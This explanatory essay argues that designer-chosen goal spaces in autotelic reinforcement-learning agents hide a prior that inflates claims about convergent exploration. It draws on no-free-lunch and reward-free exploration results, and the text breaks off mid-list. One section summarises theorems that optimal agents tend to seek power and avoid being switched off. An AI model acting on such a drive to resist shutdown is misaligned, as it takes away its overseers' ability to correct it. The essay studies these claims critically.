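# Hand-chosen goal spaces as a hidden prior in autotelic agent results

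## How an autotelic agent gets its goals, and where the designer chooses

An autotelic agent is a program or robot that generates, selects and pursues its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. The name joins the Greek words for "self" and "end". The agent chooses a goal, attempts it, checks the result and chooses again, building a repertoire of skills over many rounds. Much of the research comes from developmental robotics, which draws on child psychology to build machines that learn by playing with whatever is in reach.

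An autotelic agent picks its goals from a goal space, the set of all goals it is able to set itself, and often a researcher has drawn up that space before training starts. A robot whose goals are all positions of a ball can choose where the ball should go, but it cannot set itself a goal about the temperature of the room. The goal space also affects what general lessons people can draw from such agents. Suppose a robot with no assigned task spends its time exploring, and the exploring later turns out to be useful. How far this supports the claim that exploring is useful for nearly everything depends on which goals the robot could have picked.

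### From one reward to many goals

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state according to a transition function, and a reward function R returns a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a constant no larger than 1, usually set below 1 so that later rewards count for less. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that in typical applications a task designer specifies both the reward and the description of the state beforehand. For chess, the state lists where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and whether the king or rook has already moved, and the reward is 1, −1 or 0 for a win, loss or draw. Such a program has a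 single goal, which is explicit in its code.

Researchers extended this scheme by replacing the single reward function with a family of them, one per goal, and giving the policy the current goal as an extra input. One network can then learn to push a ball left or right on request. In the standard version, an experimenter still chooses the goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem in which the agent has to supply both the goals and the rewards. It specifies states, actions, transitions and starting conditions, but no reward function. They call this the intrinsically motivated skills acquisition problem.

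### The loop

In the survey's pseudo-code, the agent starts with an empty memory, an untrained policy, a goal space, an internal reward function and a goal sampler (the rule it uses to pick its next goal from the goal space). It then repeats the following steps.

1. Observe the initial state of the world.
2. Sample a goal from the goal space.
3. Act, with the policy taking both the state and the goal as input.
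4. Store every transition in memory: the state, the action and the state that followed.
5. Draw a batch of old transitions from memory and relabel them, swapping in other goals for the ones the agent was pursuing at the time.
6. Compute the internal reward each transition would have earned under its new label.
7. Update the policy on those rewards and, in more ambitious designs, update the goal space, the internal reward function and the sampler too.

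Much of the agent's learning comes from relabelling. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a ball into the left corner of a table and knocks it to the right edge instead. The attempt failed, but it shows how to get a ball to the right edge, and the agent can learn that from it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, note that the one requirement is a known reward function, since the agent has to recompute the reward for the substitute goal. As a side effect, relabelling applies each experience only to other goals inside the goal space. If the same push tips over a cup and no goal involves cups, the agent cannot learn about cups by relabelling that experience.

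### What a goal is made of

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). The embedding z is a compact code for the goal, such as a short list of numbers. The goal-achievement function R determines whether the agent has reached the goal, or how close it is.

In the commonest kind of goal, z is a target for certain features of the world. A feature map, written φ, turns the full state into those features, and the agent succeeds when they come close enough to the target:

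R(s | z) = 1 if D(φ(s), z) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here D is a distance and ε is a threshold. A graded version gives the agent a reward at every step that increases as φ(s) gets closer to z: R(s | z) = −α · D(φ(s), z), where α is a positive constant. In manipulation tasks, φ(s) might be the coordinates of a block. When the goal is an image, φ is usually a generative model that compresses camera images.

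The survey lists three other types of goal. A goal can be a choice among objectives, where the designer writes N reward functions and z only records which one is active; such an agent could pursue guitars or keys. A goal can be a binary condition on states, such as "grow any blue object", which many different states would satisfy. And a goal can be a weighted mixture, R(s) = Σ βᵢRᵢ(s), where the agent picks the weights βᵢ. The survey's example is Never Give Up, which trains on a mix of external reward and an exploration bonus and can choose the proportions.

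A related agent, Agent57, picks its blend of external and exploratory reward at the start of each training episode. Its developers presented this as a way of shaping rewards and did not mention goals. Colas and colleagues still class it as autotelic, because they count the picking mechanism as part of the agent. That is a fair use of their definition, but it means that an agent can be called autotelic for choosing among options, regardless of who defined them.

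The format of goals limits which goals are possible before the designer chooses any features. All the approaches in the survey judge success from one state at a time, so "jump twice" is not a possible goal unless an engineer adds a feature that keeps track of the past. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goal representations as points in a design space, each with its own implicit assumptions, and restates a theorem that supports this point. In any finite world of the standard kind, there is at least one way to divide the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones such that no reward function that depends only on the current state can rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

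### How much the engineers fix

An autotelic agent could learn four things about its goals: how to encode them, which encodings are valid goals, how to measure success, and which goal to try next. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic even if it learns only the last of these. For the simplest agents, an engineer chooses the other three.

Their finding is that most approaches do work with goal spaces and rewards that an engineer has defined as part of the task. In navigation the goals are positions of the agent, in manipulation they are positions of blocks, and ordinary straight-line distance decides success. Their verdict is blunt: drawing goals from a bounded space of this sort "falls short of solving" the problem they had just set out. "Most" deserves a closer look, though. Their classification of 27 autotelic systems has 12 in which both the goal representation and the reward are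 pre-defined, 9 that learn some or all of the representation but keep a pre-defined reward, and 6 that learn both. So the fully hand-made systems are a large minority of that list, and the claim is strongest for the goal-achievement function, which engineers wrote in 21 cases out of 27. (Whether the learned goal spaces escape the designer is a separate matter; the survey notes that they stay inside a domain someone picked, such as camera images.)

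The survey first appeared in December 2020, and a journal published it in 2022. The newest systems it classifies date from 2021, so its count describes the field at that time. Three of the four authors also wrote Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They do not update the count there, but they warn that an agent which generates its own goals may keep sampling from the same limited set forever. They also distinguish problems with a single goal space from problems in which new goal spaces keep appearing, and they describe the single-space kind as the usual one. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later overview, keeps the reward-free statement of the problem, in which agents must represent, generate and master their own goals. That statement gives the aim but does not show how many systems have met it.

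The closest thing to an update is *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which says of curiosity methods, self-generated goals and automatically generated environments that "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". *From Language to Drives* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that robots' goals emerge from interaction with the world, but designers hard-code the high-level purposes behind them or supply those purposes in structured form. Neither paper contains a new count, but both suggest that the old judgement is not out of date.

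Even a very large goal space can be designed by hand. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), researchers gave a language-model agent a space of 19,531,250 goals. They built it from a template that combines one of two actions, grasp or grow, with five slots, each filled from 25 items (six objects, six plants, six herbivores, six carnivores and water), which gives 2 × 25⁵ goals. Most of these goals are impossible. The researchers then reduced the space by a fixed ratio, keeping 125 possible goals with a plant in the first slot, 5 with a herbivore and 1 with a carnivore for every 625 impossible ones.

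### Seven choices around one ball

In a simple hypothetical setup, a researcher bolts a robot arm to a table one metre square, puts a ball on the table and lets the arm set its own goals. The designer has to make seven choices before the arm sets its first goal.

The designer first chooses the agent's body and the actions it can take. If the arm ends in a paddle, it can push the ball but not lift it, so no amount of training will let the agent achieve goals about the ball's height.

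The designer next chooses which features the agent observes. Suppose φ(s) is the ball's position (x, y). This leaves out the ball's colour and spin, the cup beside it and the wear on the arm's motors. Features that a researcher picks in this way are called engineered features, and they already favour some goals. Amir and colleagues give the example of someone at a busy road, who needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal to cross it, but needs to know which vehicles are coming and whether they are free to hail a taxi. No description of the street suits every purpose. In the usual account of intrinsic motivation, which Aubret and colleagues take from earlier work by Oudeyer and Kaplan, the agent should have no prior knowledge of what its observations mean. Engineered features are in some tension with this account, because a researcher who describes the state by the ball's coordinates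 has already chosen what the arm should attend to.

The designer then chooses how to measure distance to a goal and the threshold, ε, within which the goal counts as met. With ε at 5 centimetres, a ball that comes to rest at a random spot on a table of one square metre meets a goal in the middle about 0.8% of the time (π × 0.05²). Raising ε to 20 centimetres increases this to nearly 13%, so an arm moving at random can look slightly competent even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

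The designer separately chooses the limits of the goal space. If goals stop at the table's edge, the arm never tries to knock the ball onto the floor. Extending the goals to a square two metres on a side around the same table puts three quarters of them beyond the edge.

The goal sampler decides how practice time is divided among the remaining goals. It could pick positions uniformly or follow learning progress, the rate at which the agent is getting better at a goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, gives the common rule of thumb that a good goal is neither too hard nor too easy. Several systems in the survey by Colas and colleagues favour sparsely visited parts of the goal space. An arm with such a sampler will send the ball to unfamiliar places because its designer programmed that preference. Its exploration is therefore partly built into the experiment, and researchers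 should be slow to report it as a discovery.

The sixth choice is the world the agent acts in. This table holds one ball, nothing breakable and nobody who objects, and the researcher puts the ball back after every attempt, so the agent loses almost nothing by trying things. A second ball that rolls about on its own, or a cup that stays broken, would change what is worth trying.

Finally, the designer chooses how to measure success. The researcher may report coverage, meaning how much of a chosen outcome space the agent has reached. If that space is the table's (x, y) positions, the arm is tested on the same kind of goal it practised. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that when researchers measure exploration by counting "interesting" interactions, the experimenter decides which are interesting, and that tests on held-out goals lean towards what the experimenter thinks relevant. Sigaud and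 colleagues' 2023 paper describes a two-phase protocol that lets the agent play without guidance and then tests it on tasks drawn at random from the same environment. This protects against hand-picked test tasks, but the designer still chooses the environment. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) raises the related objection that researchers usually judge these methods by later tasks in highly specific environments, which do not directly test autonomy.

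People who build such agents already know this. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) proposes making autotelic agents useful by influencing their goal representations or their goal sampling strategy. If a designer can steer an agent through these settings, then settings chosen for convenience steer it too.

Together, the seven choices imply a probability distribution over goals and tasks, in which some are frequent, some are rare, and most conceivable ones have probability zero. This distribution is a hidden prior when a paper reports results without stating it. *MAGELLAN* lists the proportions of its goals in an appendix, so at least that part of its prior is not hidden.

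### The disputed inference

A convergent drive is a tendency, such as gathering information, that agents acquire because it helps with most goals. If such drives exist, agents with very different goals should behave alike in some respects. Autotelic agents look like natural evidence for this, since nobody assigned their goals.

1. The agent had no assigned task.
2. It explored, and this helped when testers later gave it tasks.
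3. So exploration serves almost any goal.

Parts of this claim are reasonably well supported. Aubret and colleagues argue that intrinsic motivation lets an agent gain knowledge and skills that make new tasks easier to learn, and that it transfers easily between environments because it needs no expert supervision. But they are writing about learning methods, and "almost any goal" is much broader than "new tasks".

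The hidden prior undermines the inference to "almost any goal". That inference treats the goals the agent practised, and the tasks it later met, as a fair sample of goals in general, and the sample looks fair because nobody assigned the agent a task. But the researcher did assign the arm a distribution over tasks, all of them about where a ball lies on a table. If the later tests are "put the ball on the red spot" and "put the ball by the cup", an arm that has pushed the ball everywhere will do well on both, because they come from the same narrow family. All that pushing would have been of little use to an arm whose goal was to leave the ball alone or to spare its motors.

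The arm did explore, and exploring did help. The conclusion may also be true, because a habit that helps with every position of a ball might help with a much wider range of goals. But the runs used only one feature map, one sampler and one table, so we can't tell from them whether most goals would produce a drive to explore or whether it came from these particular goals. Finding out would require changing the goals and checking whether the arm still explores.

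## What follows from the choice of goal space in theory

Some effects of a goal space follow from the definition of a goal and need no experiment. Suppose the arm that pushes a ball has the ball's position as its only feature, φ(s) = (x, y), and there is a cup on the table. Let s and s′ be two states with the ball in the same place, but with the cup whole in s and broken in s′. Then φ(s) = φ(s′), so D(φ(s), z) = D(φ(s′), z) for every target z, and every goal the arm can set itself gives the two states the same reward. Two histories in which the ball passes through the same places at the same moments therefore earn the same total reward for any given goal, even if the cup breaks in only one of them.

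So the designer has excluded every preference between a whole cup and a broken one before training starts. If the table is divided into 16 squares and the cup is either whole or broken, the ball and the cup together have 32 possible states. A goal is any set of states that counts as success, so there are 2³² goals, or about 4.3 billion. Only 2¹⁶ of them depend on the ball's square alone, so leaving out whether the cup is broken leaves the arm with one in every 65,536 goals.

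The limit applies to what the arm can aim for. Its policy usually takes the full state as input, so it can still learn to steer round the cup if the shards would stop the ball. But it will avoid breaking the cup only when that helps the ball reach its target. If the quickest push goes through the cup, a well-trained arm will break it every time. A researcher who watched a hundred such arms, each with a different target, would find that none used a slower push just to keep a cup intact. That agreement would come from φ, so the researcher could not use it to draw conclusions about goals in general.

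### "Uniform" over what?

Sampling goals uniformly still favours some goals over others, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is uneven in another. For example, let x be a number between 0 and 1. If x is uniform, it falls below 0.5 half of the time. If x² is uniform instead, x falls below 0.5 only when x² falls below 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time.

Suppose a robot arm is bolted to the centre of a round table with a radius of one metre. If a designer defines each goal by an angle and a reach and samples both uniformly, half of the goals fall within 50 centimetres of the arm. If the designer instead samples uniformly over the table's surface, a quarter of them do, because area grows with the square of the reach. The designer could truthfully report either method as uniform sampling, but the first gives the arm twice as much practice at close range.

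### Two rooms, a key and a lamp

A small world can show how the goal space affects one habit, picking up a key. The world has an open room and a locked room, each with 8 cells. The agent starts in the open room, which also contains the key and a lamp it can switch on or off. It has to pick up the key to enter the locked room. Let q be the probability that the agent's goal requires taking the key. When q is high, a competent agent will keep taking the key, and an observer may be tempted to call this a general tendency.

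Here are three goal spaces a reasonable designer might choose, each sampled uniformly.

| Goal space | Number of goals | Goals that need the key | q | q with 24 locked cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cell | 16 | 8 | 50% | 75% |
| An open-room cell plus the lamp's state | 16 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "Key held", "in locked room", "lamp on" | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |

The rooms, the key, the lamp and the possible movements are the same in all three rows, but q ranges from zero to two thirds. There are as many lamp goals as cell goals, and the lamp goals are arguably more varied because they involve an object as well as a place, but they still give the agent no reason to touch the key.

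The 67% also overstates the evidence that keys are useful. When the goal is "key held", the agent takes the key because having it is the goal. Only "in locked room" makes the key a means to something else, so only one third of the goals support any claim about usefulness.

The last column shows how easily the figure for cell goals changes. With L locked cells, q is L/(L + 8), so 24 locked cells give 75%. A designer could reach 24 without enlarging the locked room by dividing each of its 8 cells into three, perhaps because the map of that room came at a higher resolution.

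None of these goal spaces contains a goal that conflicts with taking the key, such as "key still on its hook". To find out whether taking the key helps with most goals, a designer would have to include such goals and decide how many.

### No free lunch, and when it fails

The best-known formal result about distributions over problems is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. The setting is narrow. There is a finite set X of points to look at, a finite set Y of values, and an unknown function f from X to Y. A search algorithm looks at one new point after another (repeats don't count), and a performance measure Φ scores the list of values it finds. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates the result,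 the sum

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, 𝒜)

is the same for every algorithm 𝒜, where m is the number of points the algorithm has looked at. The sum gives equal weight to every function from X to Y, including the vast majority that have no pattern at all.

Hardly any goal space contains the full set of functions, so the theorem would be of little use here if it applied only to that set. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the exact condition for a smaller set. All algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points of X produces a function that is also in the set.

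The two rooms illustrate the condition. Suppose that one of the 16 cells hides a prize and that the agent can inspect cells in any order, without having to walk to them or unlock the door. If the prize can be in any cell, the set is closed under permutation, and an agent needs 8.5 looks on average whether it inspects the open room or the locked room first. If the prize can only be in the open room, the set is no longer closed, because a shuffle can move the prize into the locked room. An agent that starts in the open room then needs 4.5 looks on average, while one that starts in the locked room needs 12.5. If the prize is always in the locked room, the two figures swap.

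Graded rewards also break the condition. When the reward rises as the agent gets nearer to a target, shuffling the rewards among the cells destroys the slope, and the shuffled rewards no longer represent distance to any target. An algorithm that follows slopes then has an advantage, which comes from the designer's distance function.

No-free-lunch theorems mostly do not hold once the goal class is restricted. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the analysis to arbitrary distributions over functions and concludes that nobody should expect the necessary conditions to hold. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that there are no such theorems outside a few extreme cases. Wolpert would point out that the search space and the set of objective values are both finite on any digital computer. These results weaken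 the use of the theorem to show that exploring can't be better than other strategies. They also mean that a restricted goal class can by itself make one strategy beat another, as it did with the prize.

Wolpert considers the formula behind the theorem more important than the theorem itself. The probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is Σ_f P(f) · D(f), where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on f. Performance therefore depends on how well the algorithm, represented by D, matches the world, represented by P. He adds that designers do specify a P(f), usually implicitly, by restricting attention to some class of problems. A researcher does essentially the same when choosing a goal space.

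He also warns that showing P(f) is not uniform gives no information about which algorithm to use. So a critic who shows that the ball-pushing arm practised on a lopsided set of goals hasn't shown that exploring would fail on other sets of goals.

### Exploring for every reward at once

Agents in a physical world can't inspect cells in any order. They have to travel to each cell, and the way to reach it is the same whatever the goal. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) identify this as the assumption that gets around the no-free-lunch result. If the world works the same way from task to task and only the reward changes, practice in moving around helps with later tasks.

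*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that is probably the best formal support for the idea that exploring serves any goal. It assumes a world with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the next state depends only on the current state, action and step. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives reward functions, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of state, action and step, and must find good policies from the data it already has. An adversary may choose each reward function after seeing how the agent did on earlier ones.

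Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each state and each step, pretend that being in that state at that step is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and run a standard learning algorithm to get policies that reach it.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan against the estimated transitions.

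With probability at least 1 − p, the resulting policies are within ε of optimal for any number of reward functions, after a number of exploratory episodes no greater than

c · [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε],

where c is a constant and ι = log(SAH/(pε)). The first step of the algorithm resembles an autotelic agent whose goal space is the complete list of states.

The guarantee covers every reward function, so it still holds for any smaller class of rewards, but it no longer holds in full when the states are restricted. If the designer's list of states leaves out the cup, the guarantee covers only rewards that ignore the cup. Leaving things out can also violate the guarantee's assumptions. In the two-room world, a state that records only the agent's cell is not enough, because whether the door opens depends on a key that the state leaves out.

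Designers are strongly tempted to leave things out of the state description, because the leading term of the amount of exploration needed grows with S², the square of the number of states. Adding the lamp to a description that lacked it doubles the number of states and multiplies that term by four. Ten extra yes-or-no facts multiply it by about a million. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a simpler algorithm that needs less exploration. It also describes a version for a particular linear approximation, which needs exploration of order d³H⁶ log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the dimension of a feature space and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This amount doesn't depend on the number of states, but somebody has to supply the features, and the guarantee then applies to rewards that fit them.

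Three further assumptions affect what the result implies about a drive to explore. Exploration uses up episodes but carries no other penalty. Reward does not count during exploration, and every episode starts afresh, so a cup broken in one is whole in the next. A goal such as "leave the cup alone throughout" would penalize the agent for exploring, but this setting has no way to apply that penalty.

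Jin and colleagues require policies only to be "within ε of optimal", which lets the agent ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. In their small example, the best policy reaches one of the states with probability one in a million. Since no reward exceeds 1, ignoring that state barely lowers the expected reward, even if reaching it is the agent's only goal.

Finally, the result concerns an agent that does not yet know its goal. Learning a single reward known from the start takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, while Jin and colleagues prove that exploring for all rewards takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². An agent with a fixed goal that explored this thoroughly could therefore use about S times as many episodes as it needs. Thorough exploration is the right preparation for an unknown reward, which fits the test researchers often give autotelic agents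 better than it fits agents that already have goals.

Gupta and colleagues work out how an agent should prepare for later tasks that all have the form "be in state g at the end of the episode". They assume the world is deterministic and the agent explores with one fixed policy until it finds the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If the policy ends an episode in g with probability ρ(g), finding g takes 1/ρ(g) episodes on average. When the agent knows the distribution p(g) from which the tester draws goals, it does best by making ρ(g) proportional to √p(g), so a goal four times as likely gets twice as many visits. When it does not know p(g), a uniform ρ minimizes worst-case regret.

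In the two-room world, a uniform ρ over 16 cells finds any given cell in 16 episodes on average. An agent that visits only the open room would need 8 for an open-room goal and would never find a goal behind the door. A uniform ρ therefore takes longer to find open-room goals in exchange for covering every cell, and the designer decides what it covers by listing the cells. In a continuous space, the round table's problem returns because ρ has to be uniform in some choice of coordinates. Gupta and colleagues themselves criticize goal-reaching agents for relying on a "hand-specified goal parameterization" and being unable to handle arbitrary rewards, and they go on to treat tasks defined by whole trajectories.

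Learning skills without rewards does not avoid this problem either. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study methods that maximise mutual information to find skills that are easy to tell apart by the states they visit. They prove that these methods do not learn an optimal skill for every possible reward. The methods do provide the starting point with the least regret when an adversary chooses the reward, assuming that the agent then adapts in a certain way.

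### Power-seeking and the meaning of "most"

All these results concern preparation for goals that arrive later. The claim about convergent drives concerns agents that have goals already, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, address it directly. They consider worlds with finitely many states, rewards that attach to states, and policies that are exactly optimal. A state has more power, in their sense, if the agent can achieve more from there on average over a distribution of rewards:

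POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with reward function R and discount rate γ. The formula subtracts the reward for being in s, since the agent had no choice about being there, and rescales the rest.

In the two-room example, suppose each cell has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Without the key, it can settle in the best of 8 cells, whose expected reward is 8/9, or about 0.89. With the key, it can settle in the best of 16, whose expected reward is 16/17, or about 0.94, so the key increases the agent's power. If the rewards are instead attached to the 16 combinations of open-room cell and lamp state, the expected best reward is 16/17 with or without the key, so the key adds no power.

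Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if a distribution puts all the reward on a dead end, the dead end has the most power of any state. To get a result that does not depend on one distribution, they count how many reward functions favour each action. The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions produced by shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second.

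They prove this for worlds with a certain symmetry, roughly that the options left open by one action include a copy of those left open by the other. It follows that, for agents that maximise average reward, optimal policies tend to avoid any single dead end, such as being switched off, when the agent could stay in other states instead.

The theorem holds for every orbit, but it doesn't carry over to a restricted class of goals, because a designer can pick members of an orbit selectively. Suppose there are 24 locked cells and each reward is given for reaching one cell and nothing else. Three quarters of the rewards in that orbit favour taking the key, and the goals "reach an open-room cell" are the other quarter. Turner and colleagues note that their counting gives each shuffled reward equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good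 rewards, which gives some prior information about them. Even so, they think it may be hard to find members of the orbit that do not reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It assumes only that changing some parameter θ, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. In its Pac-Man example, the game has three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so any decision rule that follows the values will survive under most assignments.

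The general theorem concerns a set of permitted parameters, Θ, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose that for each starting parameter, the analyst can choose n ways of shuffling parameters within its orbit that have the following properties.

1. Each shuffle turns a parameter that leads to A into one that leads to B.
2. The shuffled parameter is still in Θ.
3. Different shuffles, or different starting parameters, never produce the same shuffled parameter.

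Then every orbit within Θ contains at least n times as many parameters that lead to B as lead to A. Qualifying decision-makers include those that choose at random and those that learn by trial and error.

The second condition depends on the choice of goal space. If Θ contains rewards on all 32 cells of the larger two-room world, each open-room goal has three locked-room counterparts, so n = 3. If Θ contains only rewards on an open-room cell and the lamp, every shuffle that would send the agent through the door produces a reward outside Θ, and the theorem does not apply. Turner and Tadepalli built this restriction into the theorem, so the counting has to start from the goals that the agent can have.

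They also work through a case with rewards defined on features. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose first that rewards can be assigned to any screen the game might show at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so n is very large and nearly all rewards favour leaving the room. Now suppose that the reward is a weighted count of the four kinds of item, and that the algorithm can explore the first room, which holds a key, and three more rooms, which hold a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights makes the agent leave.

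This argument still yields a tendency to leave the room, but a much weaker one. The guaranteed ratio of weightings that lead the agent out to weightings that keep it in has dropped from a very large number to 1, though the true ratio may be higher. A stricter feature map would remove even that guarantee. If the tally counted only keys, the agent could get the best possible score from these four rooms without leaving the first.

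Turner and Tadepalli remark that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not find its way out of the first room under any such reward, so no choice of reward could redirect it. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games with rare rewards, explores far better and is therefore easier to redirect. In their argument, the tendency appears only in agents that can already explore, so citing the theorem as proof that agents acquire a habit of exploring would be circular.

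An example in the same paper shows that what "most" rewards favour depends on what one counts. Suppose the player in the first room has five possible first moves and will die unless he climbs down the ladder. If rewards attach to moves, four out of five favour a different move, so most rewards lead to death. If rewards attach to outcomes, most rewards favour climbing down, because staying alive leaves far more outcomes open. Turner and Tadepalli regard outcomes as the more useful thing to reward, and for most purposes they are surely right, but this is a judgement about which goals matter, made before any counting.

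### Novelty search and the practitioner's beliefs

Some search methods without explicit goals still depend on someone's choice of features. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search favours agents whose behaviour differs from what the search has already produced. It measures this difference with a behaviour characterization, a function B that uses the chosen features to map each agent to a point in a space with a distance defined on it. An agent's novelty is the average distance from its point to the k nearest points in an archive of earlier behaviours. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley tried two versions of B, one using the robot's final position and the other a list of its positions along the way.

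Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) argue in *Agent Spaces* that the method's exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on what the person who chose B believed about the problem, because that person decided what counts as different. In the maze, two robots that reach the same corner by different routes are identical if B is the final position and different if B is the list of positions, so only the list favours keeping both. Lehman and Stanley accept this dependence and recommend it, writing that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". Raisbeck and colleagues answer that fitting the measure this way would make it nearly impossible to separate the merits of the algorithm from the choices of the people using it.

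Specifying in advance that positions matter is sensible when a researcher wants to get a robot out of a maze. If the researcher instead wants to know whether search without objectives produces variety on its own, that choice supplies part of the answer.

Raisbeck and colleagues look for a measure of difference between agents that nobody has to fit by hand. One candidate, which they call primitive behaviour, is a weighted sum of the differences between two agents' actions in a chosen set of states. They concede that it "remains somewhat subjective", because someone still picks the states and the weights. It also shares φ's defect, since two agents that act alike in the chosen states are at distance zero even if they act differently elsewhere.

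Their own proposal lets each agent a define a distance between any two agents b and c. This distance is the average difference between b's and c's actions along the paths that a produces, with later steps counting for less. This removes the need to choose states by hand, but other choices remain, such as the list of available actions, the measure of difference between actions and the rate at which later steps lose weight. The distance between b and c is also still zero if they differ only in states that a never reaches.

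A general measure can also waste search time. A measure based on actions counts two arms that wave in different ways as different, even if neither touches the ball, so a search for novelty could spend a long time on waving. Hand-chosen features prevent this, which is a large part of why people choose them.

### No learner without a prior

The best defense of hand-chosen goal spaces is that there is no alternative, because learning requires some prior. By Wolpert's formula, an algorithm does well only to the extent that it suits the problems it is applied to. Wolpert and Macready conclude in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that, in practice, doing better than random search requires knowledge of the particular problem. If a designer removed every assumption from the ball-pushing arm, it would have 4.3 billion goals, most of them arbitrary lists of squares and cup conditions, and the designer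 would have no reason to expect it to learn anything useful.

The reply is correct, and the remaining complaint is that the prior may be unstated or may not represent the goals the conclusion is about.

An unstated prior is not always a serious problem. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the practice of choosing among methods by testing them on data held back from training. He compares it with always choosing the method that scores worst on the held-back data. Averaged over all possible problems, the two strategies do equally well. Everyone still prefers cross-validation, which amounts to a prior that is very hard to write down but that, Wolpert observes, nobody disputes. By the same reasoning, it is acceptable for a robotics paper to leave its distribution over ball positions unstated.

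But cross-validation is a tool for reaching conclusions about something else. The conclusion "most goals favour exploring" is about the distribution over goals, so a paper that doesn't state the distribution has left out part of its claim. Wolpert similarly criticises attempts to derive Occam's razor from probability theory by averaging over models instead of individual problems. He argues that they hide their assumption about the prior, and that by redefining the models one could use the same reasoning to show that any algorithm is superior to any other. The designer who cuts the locked cells into three is making the same kind of redefinition on a small scale.

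An unstated prior is easy to fix. For the two-room world, one sentence could state that goals are sampled uniformly from sixteen cells, half of them behind the door. An unrepresentative prior is harder to fix, because someone first has to say what it should represent. If the robot will work in a building where most doors are locked, 50% may be too low a share of goals behind the door. If it will tend lamps in a single open room, the right share is zero. A claim about "goals in general" has no specific building to base the distribution on, so whoever makes the claim has to argue for one.

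## Experiments that change the goal space and keep the rest fixed

There are theoretical reasons to expect a goal space to affect what an agent finds, but they don't establish how large the effect is. A researcher can measure it by running the same algorithm in the same world several times and changing only the goal space. If the results differ more than they do across repeated runs with a single goal space, the goal space caused the difference.

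Three experiments published between 2013 and 2020 follow this design more or less closely. Their learning methods are now outdated. In one, for example, a robot arm repeated its most similar past attempt with random variations. A stronger learner might remove some of the effects described below, but not those caused by information missing from the features.

### Five ways of describing the same patterns

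The most thorough of the three comes from Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020), in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*. They searched for patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a 256 × 256 grid holds a number between 0 and 1, and all the cells change together at every step:

A(t+1) = A(t) + Δ · G(K ∗ A(t)).

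The term K ∗ A(t) is u, a weighted average of the cells around each cell. The function G(u) = 2·exp(−(u − μ)²/2σ²) − 1 makes a cell grow when u is close to μ and shrink when it is far away, and Δ sets how much of the change happens in one step. Depending on the seven numbers that fix the rule and on the starting pattern, the grid may end up blank, covered in stripes or spirals, or occupied by a compact blob that moves around.

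The agent in this experiment acts by choosing the seven numbers and a starting pattern, and has no body. The outcome is the grid after 200 steps, and a goal is a point in a space of eight features that describe that grid. The search first tries random settings, then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a random target inside a box drawn around all the results so far.
2. Find the earlier run whose result came closest to the target.
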